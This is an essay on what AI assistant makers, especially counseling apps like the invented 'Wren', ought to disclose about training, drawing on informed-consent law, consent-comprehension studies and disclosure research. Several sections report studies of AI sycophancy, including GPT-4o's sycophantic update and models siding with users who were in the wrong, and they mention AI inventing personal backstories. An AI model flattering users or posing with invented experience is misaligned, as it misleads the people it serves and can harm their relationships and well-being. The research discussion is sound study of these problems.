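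Informed-consent law applies mainly to clinicians and researchers, and it usually places no duty on app companies. But courts have been deciding for more than 60 years which facts a person needs before relying on someone who knows more, and their tests can be applied to AI assistants by analogy.

### Three tests of what a patient must hear

Under the oldest test, a judge asks what a reasonable doctor would normally tell a patient in the same circumstances. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) cites the 1960 Kansas case Natanson v. Kline as an example. About half of US states still use this test, and the rest use one based on the patient's needs.

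The patient-based test is best known from Canterbury v. Spence, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. A young man had back surgery after his surgeon failed to mention a risk of paralysis. The court held that the patient's need for information, rather than doctors' habits, determines what a doctor must reveal. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about treatment.

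The UK Supreme Court went further in Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court kept the reasonable-patient test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. A small risk of numb fingertips might not trouble most people, but a surgeon who knows her patient is a professional violinist should mention it.

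The legal tests differ in what they require a clinic to disclose about its assistant. The doctors' test requires little because, as Cohen points out, doctors have no settled custom for a new technology. Canterbury would probably require the clinic to disclose that the assistant is often wrong about drug interactions. Montgomery would also require it to consider the woman who writes in Spanish. Because she uses Spanish with the assistant, the clinic could hardly argue that it had no way of knowing the assistant's test results in Spanish mattered to her.

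A US patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk occurred and that she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently if she had known about it. So she has no claim over a fact that would have changed nobody's decision.

### What people understand after consenting

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join clinical trials, or whose parents or guardians had agreed for them.

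| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| How it would keep their information confidential | 66.2% |
| What a placebo was for | 53.3% |
| That chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. The 67.0% in the table may be higher because recognising a risk on a list is easier than recalling one. Understanding did not improve over the 30 years that the studies covered. Some researchers questioned people months or years after they had signed, so the figures partly measure memory. A later review, *The reality of informed consent*, found generally lower understanding and concluded that only a small minority of patients clearly and accurately understood everything they had agreed to.

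Trial participants best understood their right to leave, which they could act on, and least understood placebos and randomisation, which are part of the trial's method. Most facts about an assistant's training are also about method. If half of trial participants don't understand that their treatment was assigned at random, a company should not expect a client to understand in one reading that a second model, trained on other people's preferences, shaped the replies she gets. She is more likely to understand that she can stop the company from training on her messages.

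### The therapeutic misconception

Some trial participants believe that researchers chose the study's procedures to help them, when the purpose is to learn something that may help future patients. Paul Appelbaum and colleagues named this the therapeutic misconception in 1982. In the studies that Tam and colleagues combined, 37.6% of participants had it.

The misconception can persist after a correct explanation. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* quotes a patient who knew a computer would choose the treatment at random but thought it would consider the patient's symptoms and pick something appropriate. A clinician in the same study recalled patients who agreed to join and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

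*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes therapeutic misconception from therapeutic misestimation, in which a person understands that she is in a study but greatly overestimates her chance of benefit or underestimates the risk. Giving her a figure can correct a misestimation, but a misconception is harder to correct because the person interprets new information through a mistaken understanding of what is going on.

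Users of assistants could make a similar mistake. Suppose a counseling app advertises that therapists helped train its assistant. A client may conclude that a therapist is somehow looking after her, when in fact a few therapists rated sample replies a year ago to improve the model for everybody. No study has measured how common this belief is, but a company could find out by asking its clients who, if anyone, reads what they write.

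### Talking it through and saying it back

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all from randomised trials. Longer conversations raised understanding by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about 70% of the comparison group. In one trial, cancer patients who also got a telephone call from a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% without the call. Videos and computer presentations had no clear effect (0.30 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero).

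Rewritten consent forms appear to improve understanding the most, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, but that figure is hard to believe. In 14 of the 21 form comparisons for which the review lists scores for both groups, the new form raised understanding by at most five points or lowered it. A few very successful forms may account for much of the average.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about length. The trial gave each of 334 US adults one of three consent forms for the same stroke drug study. The original form had 21 pages and was written at about the level of a 16-year-old's schoolbooks. The other two used much simpler language.

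| Form | Estimated reading time | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 31 minutes | 65.7% |
| Simplified, 14 pages | 18 minutes | 79.3% |
| Simplified, 3 pages | 6 minutes | 69.3% |

The two simplified forms were about equally easy to read, so cutting 14 pages to three probably removed things that people needed. A company that relies on one short sentence may also leave out too much. But the participants were healthy volunteers who could not skip ahead, and a person with a headache will not spend 18 minutes reading a notice. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, which involved people joining a real HIV treatment trial, a shorter form neither improved nor reduced comprehension.

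At least 93% of the people who read each of Emanuel's forms felt well informed, including those who got a third of the questions wrong. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they actually understood. So a company that asks users "Was this notice clear?" will learn very little about whether they understood it.

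Clinicians can check understanding by asking the patient to explain the plan in her own words and correcting any mistakes, a method called teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that interactive methods seem to work better than others, particularly when they include feedback, though the evidence from surgery is limited. Nishimura's review included three trials of quizzes with feedback, which were small and had mixed results. In the only clear success, elderly volunteers who retook a quiz until they got everything right or had tried three times scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. Few clinicians use teach-back routinely. In a 2021 survey of hospital doctors in training, 17% said they regularly asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

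Software could check a user's understanding more easily than a busy doctor can. Wren, the invented counseling app, could ask each client at sign-up, "If you tell Wren you are thinking about suicide, will anyone here be alerted?" If a client answered yes, the app would immediately tell her that nobody will be, which could matter more to her than anything else in the notice.

### Decision aids and drug facts boxes

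A decision aid sets out a person's options, gives the benefits and harms of each, and helps the person work out which of these matter most to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), found that, compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. The review covers 209 studies and 107,698 people, and the aids did not make consultations much longer (Jenkins, *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*). Usual care was sometimes a weak comparison, because it could mean general information or nothing at all (Cochrane, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*).

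A drug facts box is a shorter format, a one-page table that shows what happened to people in a trial who did and did not take a drug. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two Dartmouth physicians, designed it and tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009. Some people saw drug advertisements with the box, and others saw them with the usual small print. In the heartburn trial, 68% of people with the box chose the better of two drugs, compared with 31% of those without it. In the heart disease prevention trial, 72% of people with the box could say how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more.

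These effects are among the largest in the literature on disclosure. The box compares the drug's results with the results of doing something else, and it contains nothing about how the company discovered or manufactured the drug. An equivalent for an assistant might show that 60 of 100 people who asked it about combining two medicines got a correct answer, compared with 95 of 100 who asked a pharmacist. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. A drug company has trial results because regulators require trials, but the maker of a general assistant usually has no such results for the question a user is asking.

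### When disclosure backfires

In Moore v. Regents of California (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him about plans to develop a cell line from its cells. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect his judgement. This seems right, since a patient can hardly allow for a bias he doesn't know about, but experiments suggest that people often make too little allowance for a bias even when they've been told about it.

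In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at the jar closely. When the researchers paid advisers for the estimators' accuracy, advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers for high estimates, the average rose to about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the payment and about $24 if they did.

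Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so they earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues thought that some advisers exaggerated because they expected a discount, and others felt free to give biased advice once the estimator had been warned.

Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after an adviser revealed a financial conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it. Rejecting the advice would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt, and some felt they should help the adviser earn the money. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

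It is unclear how much of this applies to software. A client who has closed Wren is already deciding in private, and many people would not be embarrassed to doubt a program, though some who have talked to the same warm character for months might be. Warning clients presumably doesn't make a language model feel entitled to exaggerate, but it could have that effect on the people who write its system prompt. They might reason that clients know about the payment from Stillwater Plus and have Wren recommend it more often.

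*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports a more hopeful result. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them turned it down if they had to disclose it. So requiring Wren's maker to reveal the payment might do the most good if it led the company to refuse the money.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring companies and professionals to inform people almost always fail. For such a law to work, legislators have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them well, and people have to notice, read, understand and use them. If each of five steps succeeded 70% of the time, all five would succeed together only about 17% of the time. The number of disclosures is also a problem, since a person might manage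 to read one privacy notice but not all the notices, contracts and leaflets she gets in a year.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they are cheap and offend almost nobody. They consider this harmful because a disclosure law can take the place of a rule that would protect people who read nothing. They also think most people want advice and have little use for the data behind it. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that patients rarely read the forms they sign before seeing a doctor, and can only accept the terms or go without care at that clinic.

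The evidence on consent gives this view a lot of support, especially the lack of improvement over 30 years. But it doesn't fit the drug facts box, which raised the share of people answering correctly from 9% to 72%. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when people get a simple fact as they make a choice and companies respond to those choices. Their best-known example is Los Angeles, where restaurants have displayed a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that restaurants became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But Daniel Ho and colleagues showed in 2019 that a salmonella outbreak had inflated the estimated health benefit, so even a disclosure that people use may not make them healthier.

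A long notice about an assistant's training is the kind of disclosure Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise. They recommend giving people advice, so a line beside an answer about warfarin telling the user to call a pharmacist is close to what they have in mind.

### Must a clinician say that AI was involved?

Most writing on consent and AI concerns a doctor who uses a tool to help her decide. Cohen concludes that US law generally does not require her to tell the patient that she used it. A doctor also draws on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last 30 patients, and no court expects her to list them. She also does not need to know how the tool works. She may not know how a drug trial was run, but FDA approval gives her good reason to trust the result.

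Cohen sees a stronger case for disclosure when the patient asks directly, when the tool is particularly opaque or largely makes the decision, or when the hospital bought it to save money. He compares some of these situations to cases in which a patient agreed to surgery by one doctor and another performed it. That comparison is strongest when the AI replaces the doctor completely, as when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash. The law has changed little since Cohen wrote. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that there are few cases and that consent law usually imposes no duty to disclose.

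Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no ethical duty to tell patients that they use machine learning. He argues that if a tool is too risky or biased to use without a warning, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, because a warning shifts responsibility to the patient. He rejects a general right to refuse AI as too broad, and thinks patients keep their autonomy as long as a clinician discusses the options with them.

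Hatherley's reply to the argument from materiality is the most relevant to training. Defenders of disclosure say that AI use is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that patients also react to things a doctor has no duty to reveal. In a homophobic society, for example, many might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would still have no duty to come out. Hatherley adds that avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it.

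The example about the gay doctor is convincing, and it means that a survey cannot settle what is material. Hatherley is less convincing when he says that no evidence shows people avoiding doctors who use AI. In the experiment with 1,276 adults, people were less willing to book an appointment with a physician whose description mentioned AI. It is also not irrational to avoid a tool when nobody has shown that it works well for people like you. And a legislature may require disclosure because most voters want it. *Patients want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's) reports that 72% of US adults in Pew's June 2026 survey said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used, rising to 81% for diagnosis.

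Much of Hatherley's argument also depends on there being a clinician between the tool and the patient. He limits the argument to tools that support a clinician's decision, so it does not cover a person who asks a chatbot about her medicines at home.

### Matching disclosure to risk

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a middle course in JAMA in 2025. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains that they, too, focus on tools with human oversight. They have hospitals decide, for each tool, whether to ask patients for consent, notify them, or do neither. According to Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the choice depends on two things:

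- how great the risk of physical harm is, including how likely an error is to reach the patient
- whether the patient can do anything with the information, such as opting out or changing her behaviour to protect herself

The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* notes that Mello and colleagues think telling patients about every AI tool could overwhelm them and erode trust.

When a hospital does tell patients about an AI tool, Mello recommends covering six topics: that the hospital uses it, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital thinks it improves care, how the hospital monitors it, and what choice the patient has. Training data are not among these topics, but Mello includes them in a separate list of questions for hospitals to ask developers, beginning with how closely the people in the data resemble the hospital's own patients.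 A hospital can act on the answer by refusing to buy the tool, which a patient usually can't do.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose a similar three-level scale of disclosure, assent and consent, based on interviews with 20 patient advisers in one hospital network. The advisers agreed that patients should know how AI is used in their care, but were neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out. Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so they are a poor guide to patients in general. Even with that education, on average they did not claim to understand how AI models are developed.

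### Which training facts are material?

Unlike a surgical patient, who makes one large decision, a user of an AI assistant makes several small ones: whether to bring a problem to the assistant, how much to tell it, and whether to act on an answer without checking. A training fact is material if a reasonable person in her position would weigh it in any of these decisions. Because of Hatherley's objection, the fact should also actually bear on her health or on something else she has good reason to protect.

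| Training fact | Is it material? | What she might decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians reviewed its answers | Not as companies usually word it | Nothing she should |
| Its training rewarded it for pleasing users | Yes | Whether to get a second opinion when it agrees with her |
| The date of its newest data | Yes, if the answer may have changed | Whether to look for newer advice |
| The languages and groups it was tested on | Yes, if they leave her out | Whether to use it for this problem |
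| Who paid for its tuning | Yes, if the payer gains from its advice | Whether to follow a recommendation |
| Users' chats train later models | Yes | What to type |

**Clinicians reviewed its answers.** She can learn little from this statement alone about how good the answers are. It may still raise her trust, as a similar description slightly raised trust in the chatbot Sai, and it could lead her to think a clinician is checking her conversation. If no clinician will see an answer about her heart medicine before she does, that fact is material because a reasonable person would want to know it.

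**Its training rewarded it for pleasing users.** Like the doctor's plan in Moore, this fact passes the test because an aim other than the patient's health may affect the advice. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, a user who wanted to stop her treatment could have taken its agreement as an independent opinion. The fact is less useful for choosing between assistants, since most are trained partly on people's ratings. It is also easy to misunderstand, so a company should state the consequence: "It may agree with you when you are wrong." Reporting a measured rate of sycophancy would be better still.

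**The date of the assistant's newest data** is the easiest of the six to understand. A cutoff of June 2026 matters to someone whose medicine has had a new warning since then, though not to someone who wants to know what "benign" means. The person taking the medicine can act on the date by checking a current leaflet.

**The languages and groups it was tested on.** This information is about testing, not training, but developers often publish it alongside the training data. It is similar to information about a surgeon's experience. In Johnson v. Kokemoor, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would want to know that her surgeon had little experience with a difficult operation. Cohen notes that most US courts have rejected such claims because they limit disclosure to the procedure itself. But a Spanish speaker has no way to learn that nobody has tested the assistant in her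 language unless she is told. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* says that doubt about whether a model has been validated in the patient's population is among the better reasons for refusing its use.

Whether a fact is material cannot depend only on how people react to it. In the survey about rashes, learning that the training data came mostly from white, wealthy men had no significant effect on people's choices, although a person with dark skin had good reason to care.

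**Who paid for the model's tuning.** Few clients would have reason to care that a university used a public research grant to fine-tune a counseling model. But if the maker of an antidepressant paid for the tuning, and the model now tends to favour medication, the funding is as material as a doctor's financial interest. Courts have accepted some claims about doctors' financial incentives, though Cohen thinks it would be an exaggeration to say this case law ever fully developed. Given Cain's experiment, nobody should assume that disclosure is enough to protect the client. It would be safer to refuse the money, or to have someone independent test whether the model favours the sponsor's product.

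**Users' chats train later models.** This doesn't affect whether today's answer is right, so a court that looked only at medical risks and benefits might ignore it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* treats the lawful use of personal data as separate from consent to treatment. But Moore is a close parallel, since the doctor wanted to turn something he had taken from his patient into a product. Patients also care about it. In a study of AI that records appointments, described in HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026), 96.1% of patients said details of how the audio was used and where it went were very important. And users who are told can act before any harm is done.

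## What changes when the assistant is used for counseling or companionship?

A woman who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin can check the assistant's answer with a pharmacist, but if she asks whether she was wrong to stop speaking to her sister, nobody can look up the answer, and she may not even want one. Much of the benefit of counseling comes from a relationship in which people feel heard and understood. An error rate is less useful to her here, and a disclosure about who is listening could reduce the comfort she came for.

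### Advice that agrees too easily

A client may not notice when an assistant simply takes her side, because she has no answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. A forum vote doesn't settle a moral question, but a counselor who disagreed with it that often, and always in the client's favour, would not be much help.

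The researchers also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and thought its replies were better. A client's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign of good advice, and training a model on user satisfaction can make it worse, as happened with GPT-4o.

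A company could warn clients that its assistant may agree with them when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested almost exactly that sentence. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the whole conversation:

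- "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot may agree with and validate them even when they are wrong
- the same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

The two warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends. A small benefit is still possible within the margins of error. The shorter warning, for example, could have reduced people's belief that they were right by up to 0.19 standard deviations.

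The warnings also had no clear effect on how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. A client may accept that the chatbot flatters everybody and still believe what it says about her sister. She should be told about the problem, but the company also has to fix the model. It could train the model to ask more questions before taking a side, or to bring up the other person's point of view, which sycophantic replies did less often in Cheng and colleagues' study.

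### Feeling heard by software

Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to reduce the comfort they get from it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each person received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. About 455 people rated how heard the reply made them feel.

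The AI's replies scored 5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.17 for the human replies. But replies labeled as AI scored 5.13, while those labeled as human scored 5.81, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. These figures come from cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a statistics course page that reanalyzes the study's public data.

The two effects were independent, so they can be added. A truthfully labeled AI reply gained 0.57 points for its text and lost 0.68 for its label, which left it about level with a truthfully labeled human reply. Other participants wrote the human replies and were untrained, as USC (2024) notes, so the study can't show how the AI would compare with a therapist.

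*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote the replies and only the stated author varied. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. In one study, 725 people described an emotional experience and received a reply, and the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a different model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

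In Zhao's version, the AI label had no clear effect on how well people thought the responder understood them, but mainly lowered their ratings of how much the responder shared their feelings and cared. This makes sense because a good summary of a problem is useful whoever wrote it, but "I feel for you" is hard to accept from software. Disclosure might therefore hurt a counseling app's ratings less if its assistant shows understanding without claiming to feel anything.

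Companies still have a reason to blur the difference between an AI and a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 492 people did a text version of an exercise that helps strangers become close quickly. In the emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. The researchers attribute this to the AI's greater self-disclosure. An AI has had no childhood or divorce, so any such stories would have been invented, like Wren's years of experience as a counselor.

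People tend to choose a human over an AI for empathy. Michael Inzlicht's *The AI empathy paradox* describes four studies in which people chose between an empathetic reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. They picked the person 57% to 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. So a company that hides its use of AI gives many clients something they would not have chosen.

### The Koko episode

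Koko is a nonprofit service where people in distress get short, anonymous messages of support from other users. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Helpers could ask the model for a draft, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris said that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty."

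Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them. Morris replied that nobody had chatted with GPT-3 directly, and that the messages had carried a note that a bot had helped write them. It is therefore unclear how many recipients learned of the bot's involvement only afterwards. Morris also gave no figures for how their reactions changed, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of late disclosure.

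The experiments support his general point. Rubin and colleagues found that when people suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they felt less empathy and support from the reply, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly find this. Reis and colleagues found that medical advice seemed less empathic when people thought AI had helped a physician write it.

Late disclosure can also do damage that these experiments did not measure. A woman who later learns that AI helped write some of the messages she received may start to doubt all of them, including one that a stranger spent half an hour writing. A therapist who uses AI to draft emails to clients without telling them takes the same risk. Telling clients at the start may make each email a little less comforting, but they won't have to wonder later which ones the therapist meant.

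### Reminders that the assistant is not human

Some laws now require chatbots to repeat during a conversation that they are not human. The concern is that someone who talks to the same warm character every night may gradually come to treat it as a person who cares about her, and depend on it too much. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that people who confided more in chatbots they used for companionship had lower well-being. It recommends stating explicitly that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. However, the study can't rule out that unhappy people simply confide more.

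In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, questioned the case for reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen their attachment instead of weakening it.

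A man quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said he felt "cared for and listened to" by ChatGPT even though he knew he wasn't talking to a human.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that people whose only support is a chatbot may feel even more alone when reminded that it is not a person. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who was distressed to know that the companion was artificial. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage a suicidal person to think of leaving this world to join the chatbot. They cite a young person whose last message expressed that wish. The case shows that someone can stay attached to a chatbot while knowing it is artificial, but it is not evidence that a reminder caused the death.

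The most direct trial evidence comes from the plain banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, which stayed on the screen throughout the conversation. It had no detectable effect on trust, on feeling understood or on whether people wanted to return. This weakens the case for relying on such reminders to protect users. It is also only weak evidence that they are harmless, because the trial did not measure loneliness or distress. Participants sent eight messages about a conflict, which is very different from talking to a companion every night for a year.

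Longer trials have studied attachment and loneliness, though not reminders:

| Trial | What people did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), 3,534 people | Used models that sought a relationship to varying degrees, for up to four weeks | Relationship-seeking models became less enjoyable, but signs of attachment grew |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people | Chatted with the companion app Replika or played word games, for 21 days | No overall social harm; social effects were linked to seeing the chatbot as humanlike |
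| UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 students | Texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote one sentence in a journal, daily for two weeks | Only those who texted a student became less lonely |
| Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, on an experiment with over 12,000 French adults | Had conversations with a chatbot, over four weeks | The conversations may have left people lonelier |

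The Replika trial offers some support for reminders, since a notice that made the chatbot seem less human might weaken its social effects. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to see it as humanlike. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence that companies could reduce attachment by changing that behaviour. The earlier risk-card experiment gives little reason to rely on information alone, since the cards did not clearly change people's preference for AI companionship.

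If a company sends reminders, the timing and wording probably matter. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* points out that "girlfriend" and "AI" are conflicting identities, so switching from one to the other during a romantic exchange could be particularly upsetting. Wren's maker could wait for a calmer moment and add something the client can do: "Wren is software and can't check on you tomorrow. Is there someone you could text tonight?" The study of students gives some reason to think the second sentence would help more than the first, but nobody has tested either.

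### What developers disclose about training for distress

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how clinicians influenced an assistant's replies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to an October 2025 update. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal replies, analyse the model's replies, rate replies for safety, or give general advice. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each.

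It measured the results in three ways:

| Subject | Estimated fall in poor replies in actual use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Fall in poor replies to hard cases as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
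| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

All three point to a real improvement, but the first column is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies in difficult conversations dropped from 20 in every 100 to seven, or from two to fewer than one. OpenAI also judged these replies by its own standards. Clinicians found smaller improvements, though they compared the new model with a different older model and looked only at hard cases.

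Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so these rates are far from showing a single professional standard.

Even a low rate of poor replies affects many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Technological folie à deux* reports that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, so that would be about a million people.

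In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI described a further change. A model now writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. Mental health experts helped decide when the model should write a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI reports that safe replies improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, but it again gives no starting rate.

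The notes could help ChatGPT recognise danger that no single conversation would reveal. But something a person says about suicide in one chat may also affect ChatGPT's replies in another. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time but doesn't say how long. A client would probably care more about that than about the number of psychiatrists.

Anthropic puts less emphasis on the number of clinicians. It has said it works with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should handle these conversations, and with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services. The self-harm results in its system card include the actual rates, which makes them easier to interpret than OpenAI's percentage reductions. Meta's figure of more than 1,000 physicians concerns health in general, not distress.

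### What "trained with clinicians" means

A client who reads that clinicians helped train her assistant can reasonably conclude that people with relevant knowledge influenced some of its replies. If the company also publishes before-and-after results, as OpenAI did, she has some evidence that the clinicians' work made a difference.

A user who is told that clinicians helped shape the assistant's behaviour can't conclude that a clinician is reading her conversation or would approve of the next reply. The clinicians may have worked on suicide and psychosis, while she wants to talk about her marriage. An app's system prompt may also change the behaviour they helped shape.

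Expert help in training an assistant to respond to distress does not make it more accurate about other subjects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the updated model gave false answers 52% of the time on a test of short factual questions, compared with 49% for the August version.

Most importantly, a client can't conclude that the assistant will help her get better, because OpenAI's tests grade only its replies. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* argues that chatbots can help people cope and relieve symptoms for a while, but that this differs from the deeper change psychotherapy aims for. A client could feel supported every evening and still be just as afraid to leave the house. To learn whether an assistant treats a condition, researchers would have to compare clients who use it with similar people who don't.

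### What a human counselor has to explain

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain, as early as is feasible in therapy, what the therapy involves, what it costs, whether third parties are involved and when they may have to break confidentiality. They must also give the client a chance to ask questions. A trainee whose supervisor is legally responsible for the treatment must tell the client so and name the supervisor.

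Under the American Counseling Association's code, counselors also tell clients about their qualifications, experience and approach, the risks and limits of counseling, and what will happen if the counselor dies or can no longer work. Clients counseled at a distance should also learn what to do in an emergency when the counselor isn't available. Some states have their own requirements. In Colorado, for example, therapists give clients a written statement of the therapist's degrees and credentials and of the client's right to seek a second opinion or stop at any time.

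Very little of this concerns the details of training. A client hears that her counselor has a master's degree and a licence, not which textbooks he read or what grades he got. The licence can substitute for those details because a state board has checked them and can revoke it. An assistant has no licence, and a longer description of its training data would not replace one.

In early 2025, the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to act on chatbots that pose as therapists. In a health advisory that November, the association warned people not to substitute chatbots or wellness apps for a qualified professional. It also called for laws against chatbots posing as licensed professionals, for default settings that protect privacy, and for safeguards against unhealthy dependence.

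### An equivalent notice for an assistant

Wren's maker could cover the same topics as a counselor does. The details below are invented.

| What a counselor explains | What Wren's maker could write |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | "Wren is software. It has no licence and no clinical experience." |
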